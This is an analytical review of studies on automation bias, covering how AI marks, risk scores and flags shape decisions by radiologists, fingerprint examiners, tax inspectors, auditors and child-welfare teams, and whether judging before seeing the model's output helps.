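The most direct test comes from breast screening, in a study that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. The team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), describes ten readers from England's public screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked every region that scored 10 or more.

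The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the software failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and it had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases. These are the results for those two groups:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed: share that the median reader found (sensitivity) | 71% | 39% |
| Same cases: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
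| Healthy cases the software marked: share that the median reader cleared (specificity) | 21% | 39% |
| Same cases: length of a fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

In the first group, the median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers without the software and only five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. If the test compared each reader's two scores, that is the lowest value possible with ten readers, and it means that all ten did worse. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one or two careless readers, but it could depend on the particular 14 cancers, because every reader saw the same ones.

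*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that readers searched less when the software failed to mark the right area, and so missed cancers. The breast radiologist Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism".

That seems too strong, because readers fixated about 6% less often, while the share of cancers they found fell by nearly half. The fixation rate also covers the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may have looked at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, which would be the strong form of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' terms.

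### Why wrong marks did not produce more false alarms

Readers recalled fewer healthy women for further tests with the software than without it, even though it had wrongly marked these women's mammograms, so they were not simply obeying the marks. The median reader correctly cleared three of the 14 healthy cases without the software and five or six with it. Hall concludes that radiologists' scepticism towards marks is reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, because the median reader still recalled about six in ten of these women when using the software.

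The software may also have reassured readers even when it marked regions as suspicious. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy case in which the software marked three regions, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on their own, and only two did so with the software. The three marks count as false alarms in the study because they appeared on the screen. But a reader could well take a score of 10% or 35% to mean that a region was probably harmless. Readers may also have dropped their suspicion of a different region because the software had left it unmarked.

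Part of both results could have come from readers growing more reluctant to recall women in the second round, for reasons unrelated to the software. They recalled fewer women in both groups, 39% instead of 71% where the software had missed a cancer and 61% instead of 79% where it had wrongly marked a healthy case. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot separate such a shift from the software's influence. Results from a group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how large it was. Memory is less of a concern because remembering a cancer would have helped readers find it again.

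The readers also had little experience working with AI, and they used one company's product on a set of cases in which two thirds of the women had cancer. In the Swedish screening trial, about eight women in 1,000 had cancer. If software failed to mark a fifth of those cancers, and readers' success on them fell by 32 percentage points, screening would miss about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's net gain of 1.4 per 1,000 could easily include a loss of that size.

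Adding marks to catch more cancers has a drawback, since readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. The researchers want developers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. With any given model those aims conflict, because lowering the threshold catches more cancers only by marking more regions.

Language models that review computer code for security flaws show a similar asymmetry. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave eleven model configurations notes styled as output from a code-checking tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found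 it. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It could refute about three quarters of each kind when told to check the claims one by one, so its main failing was that it didn't check. Another model disputed assurances more often than alarms. The parallel with radiologists is loose, because the notes stated that the code was safe, while an unmarked region makes no such claim.

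### Twenty years of marks on mammograms

Long before the current software, radiologists used programs called computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked possible cancers on the image. By the 2010s, US radiologists used CAD for most screening mammograms.

In an early study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who later developed cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. So wrong marks probably caused false alarms here, unlike in Chen's study. The program marked sites for a second review, which is more likely to add suspicions than to remove them.

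In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 60 cases to 20 readers with CAD output and to another 19 readers without it. Half the cases contained cancer, and the program had handled half of those cancers incorrectly. Readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers that the program had failed to mark. Different people read with and without CAD, so a change between rounds can't explain the result, but the two groups may have differed in skill.

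*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 analysis of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 US patients that found no benefit from CAD in practice and lower sensitivity with its use. The analysis was a retrospective comparison, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

Later laboratory work found both errors. According to *The message matters*, a correct mark reduces misses, but when the software marks nothing or marks the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they would without it. Wrong marks also lead to more false alarms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that readers followed AI suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a risk category. Their software suggested a category for the whole mammogram, which leaves a reader less to check than a mark on one region. The extra misses recur across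 these experiments, while the effect of wrong marks varies with what the software displays and when.

Eye-tracking studies disagree about whether marks narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that a summary measure of accuracy rose by 4% with no change in reading time. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true when the cancer lies in a marked area, but the same change in gaze would be harmful when the cancer lies elsewhere. In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists found the abnormality sooner when the software drew boxes on the image but spent longer on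 the image as a whole. This suggests that marks don't necessarily cut a search short if the reader has time to continue.

### The print at the top of the list

A ranked list directs attention much as highlighted areas do, most strongly to the top entry. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database for similar prints and lists the candidates, most similar first. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches.

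In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists, each with 15 candidates, as part of their normal casework. The researchers varied the position of the true match, which affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or failed to reach a decision. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong person from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

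The examiners had good reason to concentrate on the top of the list, since most genuine matches come first, as Dror and Wertheim (2011) note in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. The experiment removed this link between position and genuine matches, and the examiners were not told.

The same report found that the software's similarity scores made no difference to the examiners. The lay participants in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* were swayed by random scores, so expertise may offer some protection against the influence of scores, though not of list order. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that is considering removing the score and shuffling the list, and calls for more research first. On this evidence,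 shuffling would reduce bias more than removing the score. It would also take examiners longer, because the match would on average be eighth in a shuffled list of 15.

More recent results are reassuring about false identifications. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared crime-scene prints with candidates from searches of the FBI's database. They wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, and one examiner made most of those errors. They wrongly excluded 4.2% of true matches. No two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of the wrong exclusions recurred, so a second examiner is better protection against false identifications than against wrong exclusions. These results show that experts can usually reject a similar-looking candidate. However, the participants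 received pairs of prints rather than ranked lists, so the study didn't test how much a candidate's place at the top of a list would influence them.

### Charts in financial audits

There is little evidence from audits. The closest experiments gave auditors charts, which can draw attention to a pattern but don't mark any entry as suspicious.

Sanderson, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *When should audit firms introduce analyses of Big Data*, tested 127 senior auditors from two Big Four accounting firms. They showed the auditors visualisations of large data sets either before or after traditional audit evidence. Auditors who saw the visualisations first struggled to recognise the patterns in them. When the patterns contradicted what the client's managers claimed, auditors who saw the visualisations after the other evidence were more worried about misstatements and added more hours to the audit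 budget.

This result favours showing charts late. Auditors who saw the charts early had trouble making out what they contained, perhaps because they didn't yet know which of the managers' claims to compare them with. The problem was not that early charts drew them away from the rest of the file. The study measured how concerned the auditors were and how many hours they planned, not how many errors they found. More concern was appropriate when the chart contradicted the managers, but auditors might react just as strongly to a misleading chart.

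The design of a chart can matter as much as its timing. In *Psychophysiological Responses to Data Visualization and Visualization Effects on Auditors' Judgments*, business students viewed the same data either as a word cloud, in which a word's size reflects its weight in the data, or as a bar graph. Their pupils widened more at the word cloud, a sign of greater arousal, though they didn't look at it for longer. The researchers then tested the two formats on 120 auditors from two Big Four firms, using data that contradicted a claim by the client's managers. Auditors who saw the word cloud recommended larger cuts to the managers' revenue figure and planned more hours of testing.

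The researchers also varied the reliability of the underlying data and found no overall effect on the auditors' judgements. But auditors who saw the word cloud were more likely to consider reliability when they assessed the accounts concerned. Only the students had their pupils measured, so arousal is a plausible but not established explanation for what the auditors did. Whatever the reason, a partner who wanted fewer questions about a client's revenue could choose the bar graph without altering any data. *Big data analytics and auditor judgment* similarly found that participants relied more on results shown visually than on results in text.

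Neither of the Big Four experiments tested for omission errors by hiding an error among entries that the software had left unmarked. The effect could be stronger in an audit than in radiology, because a radiologist has the whole image in view and may notice an unmarked cancer by chance, while an auditor has to open an entry to see the invoice behind it. But the audit plan may call for tests of other accounts regardless of what the software marks.

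An audit office could test this by planting ten errors in a ledger from a closed file. The software would mark six of the errors and some correct entries. One group of auditors would check the marked ledger, and a second group would check the same ledger without marks. The office would measure omission by comparing how many of the four errors the software left unmarked each group found, and commission by comparing how many correct entries each group rejected. It wouldn't need an eye tracker, because its software can record which entries each auditor opened. If the auditors with marks never opened the four unmarked errors, the office could require them to test a random sample of unmarked entries. If they opened those four errors but passed them, a wider search would not help.

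## Do risk flags change what auditors find, or only which cases they open?

A risk flag can lead an auditor to open a case that would otherwise stay closed, or to search harder once the case is open. Offices need to know which happens because they judge a model by what auditors find in the cases it flags, and a useless model can look good if its flags make auditors search harder.

### Desk audits in Senegal

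The most direct evidence comes from Senegal, where the tax administration let researchers redesign part of its audit programme from 2018 to 2020. In *How to target enforcement at scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) compared firms that inspectors picked by their own judgement with firms that had high risk scores. A simple formula, without machine learning, added points to a firm's score for discrepancies, such as declared sales well below what customs records implied, and for anomalies, such as an unusually low profit margin for the industry.

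Some of these were desk audits, which one inspector conducts from the office. Inspectors chose 45% of them, another 45% were selected by score, and the remaining 10% were selected at random. The researchers then randomly varied what inspectors learned about each firm, regardless of how it had been selected. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the trial's registration by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), lists three versions: no extra information, the three main risks that the formula had detected, or those risks plus a spreadsheet of the firm's tax declarations and third-party data for four years. This part of the trial separates the effect of seeing a flag from the effect of being given a riskier firm.

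The information made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start an audit, a sizeable effect given that they started only about a fifth of the desk audits in the programme. But it hardly changed what they found. About 55% of the desk audits they started ended in a demand for payment. The information raised that share by 0.4 points and lowered the average sum in the first notice to the firm by about 5%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

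These null results do not rule out effects large enough to matter to an office. The data are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 7-point rise in the share of audits that led to a demand, and with first notices roughly a quarter smaller or larger. The comparison also covers only audits that inspectors started. If the information persuaded them to open some weaker cases, those cases would have lowered the average and hidden a benefit in the others.

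The flags may not even explain the extra audits. An earlier draft by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) analysed the 2019 audits. For firms the score had not selected, flags alone raised the chance of an audit by 0.1 points, while flags with the spreadsheet raised it by 6.9. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, but the pattern suggests that inspectors valued the data more than being told what was suspicious. In the same draft, inspectors who saw only the flags detected less evasion relative to a firm's sales. That result came from 187 audits, and the 2022 version found no such loss in a sample more than five times as large.

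### Whose case is it?

Inspectors cared more about who had picked a firm than about the flags. In 2018, according to the counts in the 2022 version, they started 68% of the desk audits selected by their own side, 43% of those selected by the score and 39% of those selected at random. They treated the last two groups much alike, and their spreadsheets labelled both "New methods" without distinguishing them. In 2019 they started a smaller share of each group (36%, 24% and 25%), but the share was still highest for their own side's selections. They also felt free to ignore the programme, since 73% of the desk audits they started over the three years were not on it.

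Part of the gap arose because inspectors preferred large firms and the score selected smaller ones. But the researchers found that, at almost every firm size, inspectors were less likely to start audits selected using the score.

The abstract of the most recent version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), focuses on the choice of firms and doesn't mention the extra information. It reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to conduct audits that the algorithm had selected, and that these audits detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors had selected. Bachas and colleagues had earlier put the difference at 89%, and the abstract of another edition still does. By the new estimate, the algorithm's cases yielded 53 francs of detected evasion for every 100 in the inspectors' own cases, up from 11 by the old one.

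The abstracts don't explain why the estimate nearly halved. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the revised *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reran the researchers' code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. A computing error is therefore unlikely, but rerunning code doesn't test the choice of sample or measure, and the estimate could change again. In both versions, the inspectors' choices did better.

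The reason is harder to establish. The researchers point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. But inspectors also decided how much work to put into each case. According to the 2021 draft, they spent an average of 41 days on cases chosen by the tax administration and 19 on those chosen by the score. Larger firms take longer to audit, so the difference doesn't prove neglect, and inspectors receive a share of the fines, which gives them a reason to pursue any promising case. Still, inspectors who expect little from a firm and spend half as long on it will probably find less.

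Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a pilot in an inspections department where two algorithms predicted substantially better than the inspectors. The inspectors overrode the recommendations, so the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. Their choices didn't serve the department's other goals any better. Unlike the inspectors in Senegal, who seem to have had good reason to prefer their own cases, these inspectors apparently had none. An office could not tell from its override rate alone which of these situations it was in.

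### A score that appeared only in the morning

Child protection teams also use risk scores to decide which cases to open. A score seemed to improve those decisions in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, but effects were smaller or less consistent in other studies.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. The score ran from 1 to 20, with colours from green to red. Because of a technical fault in the county's case system, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score reduced follow-up of low-risk reports and moved some families from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. These effects faded over time, and the researchers found no effect on high-risk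 reports.

The study has data on about 130,000 referrals, counting each child in each report separately, but its main estimates use only 6,845 of them. It is also much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Once the score was in use, morning teams followed up 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk was the same. The researchers can't tell how much of that gap came from the score without knowing how large it was before the score was introduced. They describe a design that makes this comparison, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps meant they couldn't distinguish morning meetings from afternoon ones in that earlier period.

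The tables compare referrals where the team consulted the score with those where it did not, and teams may have consulted it more readily for certain families. After statistical adjustment, teams that used the score followed up about 9 percentage points fewer of the low-risk referrals. But they sent about 6 percentage points more of the very-low-risk referrals to formal investigation, which is hard to explain as a response to a reassuring score.

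A second analysis in the paper comes closer to testing a flag by itself. The colour changes at fixed points in the model's estimate, so a referral just below the boundary between orange and red is almost as risky as one just above it. Teams followed up more of the referrals just above that boundary and sent more of them to formal investigation, which suggests that the red label influenced them beyond the risk it stood for. The other three boundaries mostly made no difference, and at the lowest one, referrals just above the boundary got less follow-up than those just below it. With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two apparent effects could be due to chance.

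In the Northampton County trial, by contrast, Baron and colleagues found that the score changed decisions mainly for children at the highest predicted risk. That trial was randomised, so it deserves more weight than the morning-and-afternoon comparison. The two counties gave the score to different people at different stages, and there may be no general rule about whether high or low scores get more attention.

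### What caseworkers said about the score

Transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, give some idea of why effects can be small. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and others not to. A score below 9 meant a child had less than a 5% chance of placement outside the home within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

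Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own assessment, they usually explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked information about the circumstances. The researchers found only two decisions that caseworkers changed in response to a high score, though nobody objected to the tool on principle.

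Some of this was reasonable, because the model did lack the current allegation. But if people accept a score only when it agrees with them, it cannot correct their mistakes and may make them more confident in them. An examiner who already distrusts the caterer would welcome a flag on the return, while one who has met the caterer and found the business well run would dismiss the flag on the grounds that the model doesn't account for how catering works.

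Transcripts probably understate a score's influence, since they record only what people say aloud. Someone who sees a score of 19 before discussing a family may take an ambiguous detail more seriously without mentioning the number or noticing its effect. The county had also introduced the tool only recently, and the teams knew a camera was recording them. Yet Eiermann and colleagues note that the larger randomised trial of the same tool also found a modest impact, so silent influence was probably not very large.

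### Dutch civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, each participant received a prediction that was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert and that other evidence contradicted. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the three experiments.

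The researchers call this a lack of evidence for automation bias, but they use the term more narrowly than Jovchevski and colleagues do. In their test, someone who wrongly follows an algorithm shows no bias if they would have followed a human just as wrongly, though an audit office would still have a wrong finding. The result counts against the idea that officials defer more to a computer's advice than to a person's. A flag from an experienced colleague might steer an examiner just as much.

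The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the person being assessed. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. If auditors do the same, a flag could have almost no effect on average but a large effect on some groups of taxpayers.

Civil servants did not show this pattern. The experiment on them took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and made discriminatory decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in training, or may have been careful about how their answers would look. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody ran the same experiment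 on civil servants before the scandal.

### A flag that confirms itself

Even a small effect on how hard auditors search can distort an office's view of its model. Suppose a model has no skill, and the office examines 1,000 flagged cases and 1,000 control cases. In each group, 10% of the cases involve wrongdoing. Auditors who know about a flag search harder, so they find 80% of the wrongdoing in the flagged cases but 50% in the control cases.

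| | Flagged cases | Control cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases with wrongdoing | 100 | 100 |
| Found by auditors who know about the flags | 80 | 50 |
| Found by auditors who do not | 50 | 50 |

The office sees wrongdoing in 8% of flagged cases and 5% of control cases, and concludes that the model is 1.6 times as good as chance. A statistical test would not warn it, because chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The gap is real, but it comes from the auditors. In general,

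apparent advantage = true advantage × (share found in flagged cases / share found in control cases)

A model whose flagged cases really contained twice as much wrongdoing would look 3.2 times as good as chance in this office. Commission errors add to the effect. If auditors also record wrongdoing in 2% of the 900 innocent flagged cases, the number of findings rises from 80 to 98, and the useless model looks almost twice as good as chance.

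Auditors' distrust can make a model look worse than it is. If they find 30% of the wrongdoing in flagged cases, because they expect to find little there, and 60% in the rest, a model that is twice as good as chance will look no better than chance. A similar effect could explain part of the algorithm's poor results in Senegal, though the available figures don't show how much.

The Senegal results also suggest that 1.6 is too high for flags of that kind. The largest effect reasonably consistent with the data is that the extra information raised the share of audits ending in a demand by 7 points from about 55%, which would make the ratio about 1.13. This limit applies only to the effect of the extra information shown on the screen. Inspectors with and without that information knew which firms the new methods had selected, so a general suspicion or dismissal of those firms would have affected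 both groups alike.

In child protection, a model's score can influence the outcome it predicts. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied used a model trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home, which is itself an official decision. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams had consulted the score (0.36% compared with 0.13%), but these were only about 16 and 10 children, too few to support much of a conclusion. The researchers suggest that teams may have become better at finding the most serious cases. But if a red dial prompts an investigation, and that leads to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, the prediction will still be recorded as correct.

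### Training the next model on the findings

Offices commonly train new models on past findings, which carries the distortion into the new model. Suppose the useless model flagged restaurants but not shops, although both cheat at the same rate, and auditors found wrongdoing in 8% of restaurants and 5% of shops. A model trained on those findings rates restaurants as riskier and flags them again. Auditors then search the restaurants harder, and the next year they find wrongdoing at the same two rates.

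More data will not help, because the 50 dishonest shops that auditors miss each year enter the training data as honest. After ten such years the office has 800 findings from restaurants and 500 from shops, and the model can assign high confidence to a difference that doesn't exist. If the office then examines only 100 shops a year because the model appears to work, it can expect just five findings from them, too few to reveal the mistake.

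If detection rates stay fixed, the error persists but doesn't grow. It can grow if auditors search harder as the score rises, because each new model then gives restaurants a higher score than the last.

Audit records also lack the cases inspectors chose not to open, which makes it harder to train a model on them. When Bachas and colleagues tried to do so with Senegal's old audits, the results were inconclusive, partly because inspectors had hand-picked the firms and partly because the records were few and noisy. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues developed a method for training on cases that people had selected and applied it to Italian sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones their algorithm selected would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But correcting for which returns inspectors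 chose does not by itself correct for how thoroughly they searched them. If inspectors searched some trades more thoroughly than others, part of the estimated increase could come from auditing those trades more often.

### Hiding the flag from the people who record the findings

An office can't correct the distortion by arithmetic because it doesn't know what share of the wrongdoing auditors found in each group, 80% and 50% in the example. Nobody has counted the cases they missed. Blind review prevents the distortion without those figures. Auditors see flagged and control cases in one queue, as in the Universal Credit design, and cannot tell them apart, so a flag can't make them search harder. In the example, they would find 50 cases of wrongdoing in each group, the ratio would fall to 1.0, and the next model would not learn a false difference between restaurants and shops.

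In the same example, blind auditors find 100 cases of wrongdoing in all, while auditors who know about the flags find 130. The office could keep most of those extra findings by blinding auditors to the flags in only a sample of cases, but the sample has to be large. Even with 1,000 cases and 50 findings in each group, the results are compatible with a true ratio of finding rates anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

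The trial in Senegal came close to a blind comparison because cases picked by the risk score and cases picked at random carried the same "New methods" label. Among the desk audits that inspectors started, the score's cases were about 7 percentage points more likely than the random ones to end in a demand for payment. This is a fairer test of the score than comparing its cases with the inspectors' own picks, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The blinding was imperfect because inspectors had a note describing the indicators, and some received the flags themselves.

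Blinding also doesn't correct for what auditors usually miss, such as unreported cash. If the model has learned from their past findings to flag the kinds of cheating they are good at catching, even blinded auditors will find more in the flagged cases, and the model will look better than it is. To detect this, the office needs auditors to examine some control cases much more thoroughly than usual, checking bank records and suppliers' invoices as well as the return.

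## Does an unguided first look protect the final judgement?

An unguided first look keeps the model's output from influencing the auditor's first finding, but the output can still influence the final one. Researchers have tested this by varying whether people judge a case before or after seeing the output. People who judge first seem to follow the model a little less, both when it is right and when it is wrong, and their final answers are about as accurate as those of people who see the output from the start. The participants were radiologists, other doctors and members of the public, not auditors.

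### First answers that people rarely change

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each case. Eleven saw an AI system's assessments alongside the X-rays. The other eight gave provisional answers, then pressed a button to see the assessments and could revise their answers. The display showed the system's confidence in every finding, with a red triangle beside those at 60% or more.

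The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer. By that standard, the system was right about 94% of the possible findings, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a system that never flagged anything would have been right about 93% of them.

Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The difference came mostly from less urgent findings. For findings that need immediate treatment, the rates were 67% and 65%.

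The group that answered first changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the system, so its final answers were almost the same as its unaided ones. If the first look protected these radiologists from the system's mistakes, it did so mainly because they hardly used the system. Some of that caution was reasonable, given the number of false alarms. But the system was more accurate overall (94%) than either the radiologists who saw its output at once (91%) or those who answered first (90%).

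Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, and cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision. The radiologists who answered first rated the system as useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had reported something the system had not flagged (6% compared with 11%). The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that people who have already answered treat seeing the system's output as a formality.

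*Who Goes First?* doesn't show how often the radiologists were right to keep their first answers. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures needed to calculate this for eight radiologists who examined prostate MRI scans from 75 patients. Each radiologist decided whether a scan showed significant cancer, saw the software's prediction and the area it had outlined, and then gave a final answer. Biopsies had established who had cancer. The software was right in 69% of cases. The radiologists were right in 63% of readings before they saw its prediction and 66% afterwards.

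In 181 of the 600 readings, the radiologist's first answer differed from the software's.

| Who was right | Readings | Radiologist switched to the software's answer | Radiologist kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 109 | 29 | 80 |
| The radiologist | 72 | 8 | 64 |

The radiologists accepted 27% of the valid corrections and gave up 11% of the right answers they should have kept, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they kept ten wrong answers for every right one they gave up, so sticking to a first answer was a much larger problem in this experiment than deferring to the software.

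More generally, if *c* is the share of good corrections that people accept and *g* is the share of right answers they give up,

final accuracy = first accuracy + *c* × (share of cases where only the model is right) − *g* × (share of cases where only the person is right)

For the radiologists this gives 63.2% + 0.27 × 18.2% − 0.11 × 12.0%, or about 66.7%. Their actual figure was half a point lower because one of them abandoned a right answer three times after the software agreed with it. If they had accepted every good correction and no bad ones, they would have reached 81%. The first look preserved the information they needed to do this, but they didn't know which answers to change.

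### Right answers that people give up

Sometimes the main problem is that people abandon a correct answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 members of the public in Spain read testimonies from three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Within each case, the testimonies all supported the same verdict. A fictitious AI system's verdict matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave its own judgement and then confirmed or modified the system's verdict, while the other group took these steps in the opposite order.

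In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the system's wrong verdict were right, but after seeing it only 43% gave the right answer. Among the people who saw the verdict before judging, 37% were right. The difference between the two groups' final answers could easily be chance, so this case doesn't strongly support judging first.

People could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Only 10 of the 74 who had judged first ended up with the system's answer. Another 32 must have settled on "medium", halfway between the answer the testimonies suggested and the system's. An auditor who compromised in this way might disallow half of a legitimate deduction.

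The screen may have encouraged this. After participants gave their own judgement, it showed the system's verdict with buttons to confirm or modify it, so they were editing the system's answer instead of reconsidering their own. An audit office could avoid this by having its software display the auditor's locked finding after revealing the model's output, with the option to change that finding.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, three of which the system got wrong. In those three cases, people who judged before seeing the system's verdicts again gave better initial judgements than people who saw the verdicts first. But after seeing the verdicts, 31% of them answered all three correctly, compared with 30% of the other group. The initial judgements used a scale from 0 to 100 and the later ones used three options, so this version doesn't show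 how many people gave up a right answer.

When the system was right, seeing its verdict before judging helped people in the first experiment but made no clear difference in the second. In the first, 63% of those who had seen the verdict judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. Neither experiment had a group that judged the cases twice without the system, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

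Professionals can also give up right answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Pesapane and published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first round, with AI recommendations in the second, and with both recommendations and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps were coloured overlays showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI.

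Each recommendation was a category on a scale resembling BI-RADS, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The category can determine whether a woman gets a biopsy, a follow-up or reassurance, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw some recommendations before deciding and others afterwards.

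| Altered recommendations | Radiologist followed advice shown first | Radiologist revised towards advice shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmap | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| With heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Deciding before seeing the model's output made little difference. Without heatmaps, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for deciding first to an 8-point disadvantage.

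The two columns also measure slightly different things. Six radiologists and 60 altered recommendations make 360 readings, so the two groups of 180 appear to include every altered reading, whatever the radiologist would have decided alone. When the advice came second, the researchers counted radiologists who changed a correct first impression to follow the wrong advice. A radiologist whose first impression was wrong could not make that error. If 150 of the 180 first impressions were correct, the radiologists would have given up 41% of their correct first impressions.

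Some radiologists who chose the wrong category when the advice came first might have chosen it anyway. The unaided round could show how often this happened, but AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report whether the researchers subtracted such errors. If just four of the 65 errors would have occurred without the AI, wrong advice did as much harm after a first look as before one.

The heatmaps appear to have halved both rates. However, the radiologists used them in the last round, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The researchers' adjusted estimate also shows a smaller effect than the raw counts in the table. With heatmaps, the odds of following advice shown first were 0.56 times the odds without them after adjustment, and 0.38 times before it. Starting from 36.1%, the adjusted figure implies a fall to about 24% instead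 of 18%.

Experience helped somewhat, though there were only two radiologists at each level. The least experienced pair followed the altered advice in 41.7% of readings when it came first and revised towards it in 38.3% when it came second. For the most experienced pair, the figures were 30.0% and 28.3%. When the researchers had not altered the recommendations, accuracy across all six radiologists rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, but AuntMinnieEurope doesn't give separate results for advice shown first and second. The researchers planted far more errors than a working system should make, so the study is better evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists after a first look than of how often this happens in clinics.

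### How the order affects the final answer

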